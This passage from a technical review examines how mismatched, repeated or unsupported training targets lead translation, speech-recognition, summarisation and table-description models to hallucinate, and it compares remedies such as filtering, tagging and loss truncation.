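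They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones, and tried inserting each of 30 common words at the start of each sentence. They counted a hallucination when the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. This happened to 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the random ones.

The gap depends on how $M_i$ is defined. The 51 and 1 come from chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. The results were 42 against 2 with BLEU, and 8 against 4 with a measure that credits only exact matches. The comparison is also observational, because the team didn't remove the memorised pairs and retest. Memorised sentences tend to be unusual, and unusual sentences may be fragile whether or not a model has memorised them.

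The experiment provides little evidence about mismatched pairs, since many memorised examples were odd but correct. One was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", with the target "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". A real mismatch had also slipped into the supposedly clean corpus. It paired a German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" with an English target about a technological problem, and its memorisation value was only 0.08. This single wrong pair among 160,000 hardly affected the model's translation of that sentence, whereas the model that saw 21 wrong pairs 1,000 times each reproduced all of them.

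### Training on another model's output

A model's hallucinations can enter another model's training data. In sequence-level knowledge distillation, a "teacher" model translates the source sentences of a corpus, and a "student" model, usually smaller, learns from the translations. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary target-language text into the source language to create extra training pairs.

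Raunak and colleagues wrote an automatic detector to count hallucinations. It flags a translation if its similarity to the source is in the lowest 1% of the corpus and it either repeats itself or also appears as the translation of a different source. The detector flagged 41 translations in the original 160,000 pairs, and 120 when a teacher trained on clean data translated the same sources. A teacher trained with repeated wrong targets produced 688, while the other three teachers trained on noisy data each produced between 119 and 136.

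The increase from 41 to 120 is weak evidence of amplification. Nearly all the flagged translations were duplicates, and a model may give two similar sentences the same translation where human translators would vary the wording. The increase from 120 to 688 is more convincing because both figures come from models of the same design, and only the planted pairs differ.

For back-translation, the models translated a million English sentences into German. The detector flagged 7,280 outputs from the model trained with repeated targets, 5,009 from the model trained with unique sources and unique targets, and 3 and 12 from the two models trained with repeated sources. The team reports no figure for a model trained on clean data, so these numbers do not measure amplification directly.

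The 1% limit also hides most of the copying, since it allows at most 10,000 flags in a million sentences. Before applying it, the team found 176,184 translations that the repeated-target model had given to more than one source, compared with only 67 and 65 for the models trained with repeated sources. About 18% of the repeated-target model's output was duplicated text, most of it presumably planted sentences. This is much stronger evidence of copying than the two cases out of 21 in the same translation direction. Copying can also lead to loops when the output is used as a back-translated corpus, because the duplicated German becomes the source and each copy has a different English target, which is the pattern that produced loops.

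Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained students on outputs of this kind, which Raunak and colleagues had not done. Their paper, *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, covers five translation directions, with corpora of 12 to 48 million pairs. On average, the students looped 31% more often than models of the same size trained on the original targets, although in Polish–English they looped slightly less. The students also produced 13.8% more detached hallucinations. The researchers counted a translation as a detached hallucination if a model gave it for at least five sources and a quality-scoring program did not rate it highly.

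The changes are small in absolute terms. For English–German, the rate of detached hallucinations rose from 0.56% to 0.65%, and the rate of loops rose from 0.014% to 0.021%. Dankers and Raunak also did not add any mismatched pairs, so their comparison shows that distillation increases hallucination, but not how much of it came from mismatched pairs in the web data.

Better training data for the teachers reduced looping in the students. The researchers briefly trained the teachers further on 500,000 pairs whose targets the teachers already reproduced almost exactly and with high confidence. The resulting students looped 59% less. The same amount of training on randomly chosen pairs made looping about 10% more frequent. Generating the teacher's translations by beam search, instead of taking the most likely word at each step, also made the students loop less often than the comparison models.

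Distillation also had a benefit, because students translated sources with poor original targets better than either the teachers or the comparison models did. A teacher seldom reproduces an isolated wrong target, so its output contains fewer such errors than the original corpus, but the student also learns any hallucinations the teacher produces repeatedly. Whisper large-v3 was trained mostly on large-v2's transcripts, so both effects could apply to it.

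### The same recipe in speech

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied the four patterns to a speech recogniser. They trained an encoder-decoder model on 360 hours of LibriSpeech, about 104,000 utterances from audiobooks, and added 10,000 utterances with wrong transcripts. They call this 8% noise. They then doubled this to 20,000, or 16%, because 8% produced few hallucinations. The table shows the WER at 8%, both on clearly read test recordings and averaged over four evaluation sets, two of which contain more difficult speech.

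| Added pairs | WER, clear speech | WER, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 11.4% |
| Repeated sources, unique targets | 7.0% | 12.2% |
| Unique sources, unique targets | 8.5% | 13.9% |
| Repeated sources, repeated targets | 10.7% | 15.4% |
| Unique sources, repeated targets | 16.8% | 27.4% |

Repeated targets did by far the most damage, and most of the errors were copies of the planted transcripts. About 8% of the outputs from the model trained on repeated targets were hallucinations, compared with 1% to 2% for the other models. WER rose by about 9 percentage points on the two clear sets and 23 on the two difficult ones. The larger rise on difficult speech fits the mixture formula, because a planted sentence needs less probability to be the most likely output when unclear audio allows many transcripts.

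Frieske and Shi suspected that some models were prone to hallucinate in ways that ordinary recordings would not reveal, so they devised a stress test. It works in three steps:

1. The model transcribes an utterance. If the WER is below 30%, the utterance goes on to the next step.
2. The researchers put one second of loud random noise in front of the speech, and the model transcribes it again.
3. The new transcript counts as a hallucination if its WER is above 30%, its cosine similarity to the correct transcript is below 0.2, and its perplexity is below 200.

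Cosine similarity compares two sentences as vectors, and a value near zero indicates that they have little in common. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so the limit of 200 excludes strings of random words. The rules are meant to separate hallucinations from mishearings. In the paper's example of a hallucination, the recogniser transcribed a sentence about a Captain Lake as a conversation with a girl named Annabel.

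The model trained with unique sources and unique targets hallucinated more after the burst of noise, while the clean model made similar errors with and without it. The hallucinations were rarely copies of training transcripts, though some contained names from them. Noise spread through the whole utterance did not increase hallucination and mainly caused mishearings.

Frieske and Shi conclude that WER fails to reveal this susceptibility, but the evidence is mixed. The unique-target model's average WER was 13.9%, against 11.4% for the clean model, a substantial relative increase of 22%. However, WER did not identify the type of error. The model trained with repeated pairs scored worse, at 15.4%, but its extra errors after the burst of noise were mostly loops that kept much of the correct transcript.

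The researchers also used their judgement to set the thresholds, based on how the scores were distributed in their own results, and a different cut-off would change the counts. When they tried the test on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, the burst of noise was too weak to cause hallucinations because many of the recordings are already noisy. The test therefore needs new settings for each kind of audio, which makes it hard to compare models across datasets.

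### What recurs and what does not

Copying wrong targets from the training data is the result that holds in both translation and speech. When the same wrong target was paired with many different sources, the models produced it for sources they had never seen. These outputs are evidence that the planted pairs caused the errors, since a model is very unlikely to produce a planted sentence word for word by chance.

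Raunak and colleagues got loops from repeated sources with unique targets, while Frieske and Shi got them from repeated pairs. Frieske and Shi describe their result as agreeing with the earlier one, but in Raunak and colleagues' translation experiment, the model trained on repeated pairs reproduced the planted targets when given their sources.

The teams' results may disagree partly because their tests differed. The translation team looked for loops on the 21 planted sources, while the speech team looked for them on ordinary utterances with noise in front. The translation team's distillation data are closer to the speech test because the models were translating ordinary sentences from the talks. In those data, the team's detector found repeated phrases in 29 translations by the model trained on repeated pairs, 24 by the model trained on repeated sources with unique targets, and 17 by the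 clean model. These counts, out of 160,000 translations, are too small to show that either pattern causes more looping on ordinary input.

Models may loop even without repetition in the training data. In *Beyond Noise*, Briakou and Carpuat (2021) introduced small errors into about 750,000 English–French pairs from Wikipedia that a classifier had judged equivalent. They replaced phrases, deleted parts of the source or target sentence, or substituted more general or more specific words. Models trained entirely on pairs with replaced or deleted phrases looped more often, although most of each target was still correct. Word substitutions had less effect on looping but lowered BLEU the most.

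Briakou and Carpuat then used real mismatches from the same Wikipedia collection. When these made up 55% of the training data, loops were almost twice as frequent as in a model trained on equivalent pairs alone. Models trained on the faulty pairs also assigned lower probabilities to the words they generated. Loops may therefore be a general symptom of a decoder's uncertainty about the next word, which several kinds of bad data can cause. Developers can search the corpus for sentences that a model has copied, but they can't trace loops to their source this way.

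### Which faults do the most damage

The four patterns all use fluent targets in the right language. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) compared a wider range of faults. They took a clean German–English corpus of about 83 million words and word parts per language and added faulty pairs equal to between 5% and 100% of its size, so at most half of the training data was faulty. The model trained on the clean corpus alone scored 27.2 BLEU.

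| Added pairs | BLEU at 5% | BLEU at 20% | BLEU at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated English target | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| English target with its words in random order | 27.0 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| French target | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Untranslated German target | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Raw web data | 27.4 | 24.7 | 17.3 |

Unrelated targets lowered the score by only 1.9 points, even when they made up half of the data. The researchers made them by shuffling the clean targets, so few wrong answers recurred. Untranslated targets, however, all train the model to copy the source. With 20% of these added, 60% of the model's outputs were exact copies of the German. Although such copying isn't hallucination, the result shows that a consistent fault can do far more harm than a much larger number of inconsistent ones.

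When half of the training targets were in French, only 6.7% of the outputs were. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to subject matter, since the French pairs came from a different type of text than the test sentences. The model had learned to write French mainly for sources that resembled the ones in those pairs.

In a sample of 200 pairs from the unfiltered version of ParaCrawl, a collection of translations gathered from the web, only 23% were acceptable. Another 41% were misaligned, meaning that the two sentences were not translations of each other. In 10% both sentences were German, and in 4% the source and target were identical. Adding this raw data to an equal amount of clean data lowered the neural model's score by 9.9 BLEU points but raised an older statistical system's score by 1.2.

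Misalignment was the most common fault in the sample, but it probably did not cause most of that loss. Adding shuffled pairs lowered the score by at most 1.9 points, whereas adding untranslated German targets equal to only 5% of the clean corpus lowered it by 9.6. The number of bad pairs in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to their effect. If many of the identical pairs in the raw data were German, they could have caused much of the loss on their own.

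Khayrallah and Koehn did not count hallucinations, so the small loss from unrelated targets does not show whether the model invented text.

### From planted pairs to real corpora

Real mismatches are usually less obvious than shuffled ones. Meng, Wu and Monz (2024), in *How to Learn in a Noisy World?*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much meaning the two sentences in a pair shared. Shuffled pairs averaged 1.2, and misaligned pairs from ParaCrawl averaged 3.1. In one real example, the English sentence says that alcohol poisoning is the biggest cause of death, and the Dutch sentence says that hunting is.

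A model trained on translation pairs that are correct except for one detail seems more likely to add an unsupported detail to an otherwise faithful sentence than to produce unrelated text. Experiments with shuffled pairs may therefore exaggerate the risk of unrelated output and miss unsupported details, which are harder for a reader to notice.

Meng and colleagues built more realistic mismatches by choosing, for each source, a wrong target with a similar meaning. When they substituted these for half of a German–English corpus of 5.8 million pairs, BLEU fell from 33.5 to 30.5. Simply removing the same half lowered it to 32.0, so half of the loss came from the wrong targets and the rest from having less correct data. The mismatches did more harm in a smaller English–Sinhala corpus of 0.9 million pairs, where BLEU was 20.8 with half the pairs removed but as low as 14.2 with mismatches in their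 place. Mismatches thus harm languages with little data the most, as the label-noise experiments with digits would suggest. Here too, the researchers measured translation quality and did not count hallucinations.

Larger models that have already learned a language from other text can resist scattered errors well. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the effect of replacing 20% to 40% of reference translations with unrelated sentences when fine-tuning three pretrained models. At 40%, the score of Llama-2, which has 7 billion parameters, fell only from 51.95 to 50.37 BLEU on English–French. The much smaller GPT-2 fell from 5.08 to 1.84, but it had barely learned to translate even from clean data.

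In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a consistent error by training Llama-2 on English–German examples whose targets a program had translated one word at a time. After 1,024 examples, the model translated word by word in other languages too, and turned a German complaint into "The find I honestly said very annoying". Quality had already dropped somewhat after 32 examples. The effect was weaker when the faulty targets were in Hausa, which Llama-2 hardly knew. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model could not recognise the fault well enough to imitate it. Word-by-word translation is bad style more than invention, but how quickly the model changed shows that pretraining does not protect it from a fault that all its new examples share.

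Neither study counts hallucinations or repeats the four patterns, so they do not show how often a large pretrained model would copy a planted sentence. The experiments on smaller models show that mismatched pairs can cause hallucination, but the reported rates depend on the researchers' choices, above all how often each wrong target recurs.

In the translation experiment, each repeated target appeared in about 0.55% of the training pairs. Whisper's first corpus would contain about 82 million segments if each lasted 30 seconds, so the same share would be about 450,000 copies of one wrong sentence. That seems extreme for the whole corpus, but far fewer copies would be enough to reach that share within a narrow class of audio, such as closing music.

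Frieske and Shi paired their wrong transcripts only with speech, not with silence or music, where the mixture formula predicts the strongest effect. Their results therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a recogniser trained on text paired with silence or music would output text when nobody is speaking.

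## Summaries and table descriptions that say more than their sources

Researchers created most of the bad pairs in the experiments described so far, but many occur naturally in corpora for summarisation and the related task of describing a table in words. A person can check a sentence against a short article or table fairly quickly, so researchers have counted unsupported statements by hand in both the training targets and the models' output.

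### Pairing texts that already exist

Writing summaries by hand is slow, so these corpora use existing texts instead. XSum contains 226,711 BBC news articles, each of which begins with a one-sentence introduction by the journalist. That sentence is the target, and the rest of the article is the source. WikiBio pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia biography (the panel of facts beside the text) with the opening of the article, usually its first sentence, and has about 583,000 training pairs. RotoWire pairs the statistics of a basketball game with a journalist's report and has about 4,900 pairs.

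None of these writers was summarising the paired source. A sports reporter, for example, has watched the game, while the box score contains only numbers. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from WikiBio. The infobox for Michael Dahlquist lists his dates and places of birth and death, his occupation (drummer) and his instrument. The target sentence correctly adds that he played "in the Seattle band Silkworm", which the infobox doesn't mention. This is reference divergence, in which the target (also called the reference) contains a fact that is absent from its source.

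Divergence also distorts evaluation. Dhingra and colleagues compared possible descriptions of Dahlquist with the reference using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. One that falsely put him in "the California band Grateful Dead" scored 0.79, while one that correctly called him a drummer from Seattle, Washington, scored 0.73, because the false one shares more of its wording with the reference. ROUGE, another score based on shared words, had a correlation of −0.59 with human preferences across 13 versions of one model, so a developer who used it to choose among those versions would tend to pick a worse one.

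### What human raters counted

Dhingra and colleagues asked three people to judge each WikiBio reference in a sample drawn from 1,100 tables. By majority vote, 62% contained information that the raters could not infer from the table. The raters often disagreed about what counts as a reasonable inference, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a table gives Paris as a birthplace, some people will infer that the person is French and others won't, so the 62% depends partly on how strict the raters were.

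*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed count of hallucinations in summaries. Trained annotators checked five summaries of each of 500 XSum articles, which were the journalist's sentence and the outputs of four models. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked the same word as unsupported. The annotators distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add information from outside it.

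| Source of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen (recurrent network that can copy words) | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S (transformer) | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BERTS2S (the same transformer, pretrained) | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| Journalist | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | – |

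The models hallucinated about as often as their training targets did, as one would expect from the mixture formula. But this is only a correlation, because Maynez and colleagues did not change the training data. Pretraining also made a difference, since BERTS2S produced fewer hallucinated summaries than TranS2S with the same training pairs. The models misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, so imitation of the targets probably doesn't account for most of those errors.

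The additions also differed in quality. Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' additions were true without checking them. In one example, the journalist's sentence gives the year of a London mayoral election, 2016, which the article leaves out. In a model's summary of the same article, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" has been elected mayor. The politician was the Conservative Zac Goldsmith, and his party had only chosen him as its candidate.

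Maynez and colleagues report that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. According to the table, 89% to 97% of hallucinated summaries failed the truth check, depending on the model. These figures may be somewhat too high, since a summary passed only if all three annotators judged it entirely true. Even so, the models learned to add the kinds of details that journalists add, but usually got them wrong.

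Models do not always add as much unsupported information as their targets do. When Dhingra and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of WikiBio descriptions, the best family of models scored 0.40 and the references 0.20. The researchers had told raters to penalise information that was not in the table, even if it was true. A fact such as the name Silkworm is specific to one person, so a model that picks the most likely words will seldom produce it and may stop after "drummer".

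### Adding and removing unsupported sentences

In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of divergence directly. They started with Autochart, a handcrafted set of chart descriptions without unsupported text, and made a noisy copy by inserting sentences generated by the language model GPT-2. Each insertion continued a sentence from the description, so it was fluent and roughly on topic but had no basis in the chart. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, on each version and read 50 outputs from each. The model trained on the original data produced no hallucinations, while the model trained on the noisy copy produced 27, and 43 of its 50 outputs were repetitive.

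This is strong evidence that unsupported additions in the targets cause unsupported additions in the output. The result also differs from the experiments with shuffled translations, where unique wrong targets had less effect. GPT-2's sentences presumably varied too, but the model trained on them learned a consistent pattern: a chart description includes something that isn't in the chart.

The team then tried the reverse with real data from the statistics website Statista, where 20 of 50 references contained unsupported information. They turned each chart into a line of text and used a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to check every sentence of the summary against that line. They deleted sentences with a low entailment score. Maynez and colleagues had found some support for using such scores, which correlated at 0.43 with human judgements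 of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 or less for ROUGE.

After this cleaning, outputs with hallucinations fell from 18 in 50 to 4 in 50. In a separate survey, five people rated each summary. They reported outside information in 17% of ratings, down from 38%, and judged the numbers correct in 76%, up from 56%.

The filter made mistakes in 31 of the 100 summaries that the team checked. Because the filter deletes sentences without replacing them, the model learned to write less, and 28% of its summaries were a single sentence. Informativeness ratings fell from 3.8 to 3.6 out of 5, which was not statistically significant, and fluency did not decline. Part of the improvement may come from length alone, since shorter summaries have less room for errors.

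Adding the missing information to the source can also reduce divergence. An earlier input format left out the chart's title, so the model had to infer what the numbers described. When Obaid ul Islam and colleagues added the title and left the targets unchanged, an automatic contradiction score fell from 67.8 to 23.5. The model also received the title during testing, so the improvement reflects both better training pairs and more informative test inputs.

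### Models copy the kind of fault in their data

The E2E corpus contains restaurant descriptions that crowd workers wrote from lists of attributes, such as the food, price and customer rating. The descriptions' main fault is that they leave attributes out. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation*, had people check a sample of the pairs. In 24% of them, the description left out an attribute from the list, and in 4% the two disagreed. The raters found no descriptions that added an attribute.

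Nie and colleagues corrected the attribute lists and left the descriptions unchanged. They trained a program to read attributes from a description, retrained it several times on its own most confident results, and then used it to write a new list for every description. A standard model trained on the original pairs gave exactly the right attributes in 44% of its outputs, and the same model trained on the corrected pairs did so in 94%. Nie and colleagues present this as a reduction in hallucination, but nearly all of the improvement came from fewer omissions. In a sample of 100 inputs, omissions fell from 51% to 3%, while additions fell only from 4.0% to 2.7%.

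Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, made a similar correction with handwritten text-matching rules. They also repaired additions and omissions separately. The table shows their basic model's errors on the corrected test set as a percentage of attributes, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Added | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
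| Original | 0.34% | 9.81% |
| Only additions repaired | 0.02% | 11.58% |
| Only omissions repaired | 0.43% | 2.84% |
| Both repaired | 0.17% | 1.31% |

The model's additions almost disappeared when Dušek and colleagues repaired additions in the training data, and did not fall when they repaired only omissions. Two versions of the model with an extra step for choosing among candidate outputs show the same pattern. Repairing additions did little for the total error rate, as Dušek and colleagues emphasise, because the model rarely added anything. The rates of addition are very low, and the rules recognise only a fixed set of restaurant attributes, so they would miss any other kind of invention.

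Correcting the training data did not fix every model. SC-LSTM, a different design, got 31.5% of attributes wrong when trained on the original data and 29.4% when trained on the corrected data, both measured on the original test set. Its additions rose from 2.8% to 3.9%.

### Targets trimmed by hand

*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) combined automatic pairing with human editing. Software first searched Wikipedia for a table and a sentence that seemed to belong together, for example because they shared a number of at least three digits or the sentence matched three cells in one row. Annotators found that the table supported no part of the sentence in about 30% of pairs. For the rest, they highlighted the supporting cells, deleted every unsupported phrase, replaced pronouns with names, and corrected the grammar.

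One original sentence said that a sprinter, called only "she", had won a German under-23 title over 100 metres and was then selected for the 1995 World Championships. The table listed the championships but not the national title. The edited target reads "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." Deletion changed 85% of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens.

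The result was about 120,000 training pairs with unusually good targets. Raters judged 93.6% of the references to be faithful, but only 76.2% of the best model's outputs, so about a quarter of its sentences contained something unsupported even though it was trained on carefully edited data. Parikh and colleagues did not train a model on the unedited sentences, so their experiment doesn't show how much the editing helped.

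Some of the errors that remain despite the editing probably arise because the annotators saw the whole table, while the best models received only the highlighted cells, their headers and some titles. One reference states that the 1956 motorcycle season had six grand prix races, which an annotator could confirm by counting. The model wrote eight, but it could not count the races from the cells it received, so the reference still diverged from the model's input. Supplying the full table lowered BLEU from 43.9 to 26.8, probably because many of the tables are very large. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output* (2024) also traces factual errors in ToTTo to problems in the inputs.

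### Labelling bad pairs instead of deleting them

Deleting pairs or phrases discards useful text along with the errors. Fillippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, kept all of WikiBio and told the model how noisy each pair was. The simpler of her two noise measures is the share of the target's words that do not occur in the source:

$$\text{hal}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|},$$

where $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the sets of words in the source and the target. If six of a target's ten distinct words occur in the infobox, the score is 0.4. Fillippova divided the scores into five bands and put a tag for the band at the start of each input. In use, the model always receives the tag for the least noisy band. In terms of the mixture formula, the tag separates inputs with a high share of bad targets from those with a low share, so the model can learn different behaviour for each.

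Word overlap wrongly penalises paraphrases and sensible inferences. One target describes a man as a footballer and manager, which a reader can infer from the clubs in his infobox, although neither word appears there. A second measure compares two models, one that sees the source and one that sees only the target text so far. It counts a word in the target as unsupported if the first model predicts a different word and gives the target's word a lower probability than the second model does. A word that the source doesn't help to predict probably didn't come from it.

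People then rated the outputs for 200 infoboxes:

| Training on all pairs | Faithful | Fluent | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 51% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Word-overlap tag | 76% | 93% | 4.3 |
| Two-model tag | 66% | 96% | 4.5 |

The architecture and training pairs were the same in all three cases, so the gain came from the tag. With the two-model measure, the tag did not reduce coverage or fluency. Training on only the cleanest 20% of pairs worked less well than training on all of them with tags. By automatic measures, precision hardly changed (76.3 against 75.9 for the untagged model), while recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7 and BLEU from 41.0 to 31.9.

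### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto proposed a way to ignore bad targets without first finding them. Among the 300 Gigaword headlines that they had checked, those with facts missing from the source had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the others. Of the headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained new facts. A high loss is therefore a rough sign of divergence, and their method, called loss truncation, uses it as follows:

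1. Train the model on all pairs in the usual way. At the start of training every loss is high, so the losses reveal nothing yet, and even a divergent headline can teach the model good grammar.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the threshold above which a chosen fraction $c$ of them lies.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above the threshold, so that it no longer affects the weights.
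4. Update the threshold every 10,000 examples.

For Gigaword they set $c$ to 0.6, which excluded 60% of the examples from the later part of training, more than the 35% that needed new facts. To produce reliable headlines, they generated many candidates for each article and picked at random from the 10% with the lowest loss.

The theoretical case for the method is a bound on the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the data's, a measure that runs from 0 (identical) to 1:

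$$|\hat{p} - p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV}^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat{p}) + 2c + c^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the data distribution after truncation. The bound is informative only when $2c + c^2$ is less than 1, which requires $c$ below about 0.41. At 0.6 the right-hand side is at least 1.56, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the Gigaword model, and the case for it rests on the experiment.

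In that experiment, crowd workers scored headlines by how much of their information appeared in the article. Truncation combined with the selection step scored 3.79, beam search from an ordinary model 3.51, and random sampling from an ordinary model 2.96. The human headlines scored 3.63, lower than the truncated model's, because many contain outside facts. Kang and Hashimoto did not report a factuality score for truncation alone or for the selection step applied to an ordinary model, so the effect of truncation by itself is unknown. The selection step also made the headlines much less varied, with a diversity score of 0.12, compared with 0.88 when the truncated model sampled freely.

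Loss truncation, which drops training examples with high loss, should work best when bad targets are unpredictable. It may also drop a correct but unusual headline, and it keeps a wrong target that recurs thousands of times, because the target soon becomes easy to predict and its loss falls. In a speech corpus where the same sign-off accompanies many silent clips, loss truncation could therefore remove odd but accurate transcripts and keep the sign-off.

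### Whether true additions are a fault

Some researchers don't regard added facts as errors. Maynez and colleagues argue that hallucinations are acceptable "if they lead to better summaries" that are true given the article and background knowledge. A good match report includes context that the box score lacks, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues agree that outside information makes chart summaries more interesting. A model trained on a corpus with this information removed will write plainer text.

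This is a reasonable view of what people should write, but it doesn't justify training on such references without further measures. The journalist knows the background, but the training pair doesn't show the model where the extra fact came from. In the XSum study, at least 89% of each model's hallucinated summaries failed the truth check. Pretraining helped BERTS2S achieve the largest share of true additions, and a model with more knowledge should do better still. But its additions would depend on what it had memorised, which a reader cannot check against the article. A developer who wants background facts could put them in the source, as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did with chart titles.

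### Large language models and unfamiliar facts

Most of the models above are small by current standards, and their hallucination rates are a poor guide to those of systems in use in 2026. But *SCOPE* (2025) reports that large language models still often produce unfaithful output after standard fine-tuning for summarisation and table description, and that older remedies give mixed results on them. Its own remedy adds a second training stage, in which the model learns to prefer faithful texts to automatically generated unfaithful ones. This improved faithfulness in models of up to 7 billion parameters, according to both automatic measures and human judges.

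Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, collected summaries from several language models and used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported phrases. They tested three ways to train on these labels, and the most effective was unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the marked words. The labels make bad text useful for training, much as Filippova's tags did for whole pairs. Neither remedy shows that divergent references caused the original errors, since training a model to avoid a fault can work whatever its cause.

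Related research examines fine-tuning on facts that a language model did not learn in pretraining. Here the model has no article or table to draw on, so it has to answer from memory. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S model with questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked each question repeatedly, with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained only correct answers but different shares of unknown facts.

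The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, a model trained only on unknown facts answered 25.8% of test questions correctly, down from 37.5% at the earlier point. On questions that it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the datasets, a simple linear equation described the results well:

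$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the dataset and each $N$ is the number of examples of that type the model had learned. True targets had thus made the model give more false answers, even about kinds of facts that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" made the model more reliable when it did answer. With half of the examples unknown and 50 training passes, accuracy on answered questions rose from 38.8% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 55.6% of them. Across all questions, correct answers fell from about 39% to 34%, and wrong answers fell from about 61% to 21%. Filtering out unknown facts also prevented most of the harm, but filtering too strictly reduced accuracy. A model trained only on the facts it knew best scored 40.5%, while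 one trained on facts it sometimes got wrong scored 43.6%.

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers and note that filtering still needs testing on longer texts. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) extends the idea by selecting instruction data that match what the model already knows. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Translation models similarly copy wrong targets that are repeated in training, although here the answers were correct for the training questions.

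The cause of the effect is less settled. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model probably learns to give answers it has no basis for. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared this explanation with others and found that a main cause was interference, in which new facts disrupt stored facts with similar internal representations. The more these representations overlap, the more the model forgets. Self-distillation, which keeps the model's output close to what it was before, reduced the damage. So did freezing some of the weights when the model didn't need to learn new facts.

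If interference is the main cause, these experiments are weaker evidence about summarisers and speech recognisers than they appear. A summariser can take its facts from the article, so it depends less on facts stored in the model. The chart experiment is closer to that situation because its only change was to add unsupported sentences to the targets. The model then began to write unsupported sentences too.

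## Experiments that filter web-scale speech corpora

A million hours of audio is too much to check by ear, so speech researchers test their data indirectly. They use a program to remove suspect audio-transcript pairs, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on everything. Most use word error rate (WER) for the comparison, which can fall even if the model hallucinates as much text as before.

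### Whisper's invented speaker names

One early experiment targeted a specific kind of hallucination. Because some of its training transcripts included speaker labels, Whisper had learned to guess speakers' names, and its guesses were plausible but almost always wrong. It stopped guessing names after Radford and colleagues fine-tuned it on transcripts without those labels.

The team did not try the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen transcripts, so any further training might have helped. That seems unlikely, since the only fault they removed from the targets is also the one that vanished from the output.

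The fix depended on identifying the bad training targets. Speaker labels have a recognisable format, so a program can separate transcripts that contain them from those that don't. Checking the format won't find a caption that belongs to a different part of the video, because it looks like any other caption.

### One model, six versions of the data

In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open test of filtering. They built Ai2's pool of 3 million hours of English audio and copied Whisper's architecture so that they could change the data while keeping the model, training code and tests fixed. For the filtering experiments, they used the smallest model, with 39 million parameters, and averaged its WER over 14 test sets of short recordings. For the baseline data, they checked that both the speech and the text were English but did not check transcript quality.

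| Pairs removed | Hours kept | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,010,447 | 37.2% |
| Mostly upper-case or lower-case transcripts | 1,367,506 | 32.4% |
| Transcripts with repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 22.7% |
| Repeated lines, or mostly upper case | 1,139,722 | 21.9% |
| Repeated lines, or mostly upper or lower case | 944,106 | 22.6% |
| Uploaded text that differs too much from a machine transcript | 908,923 | 20.7% |

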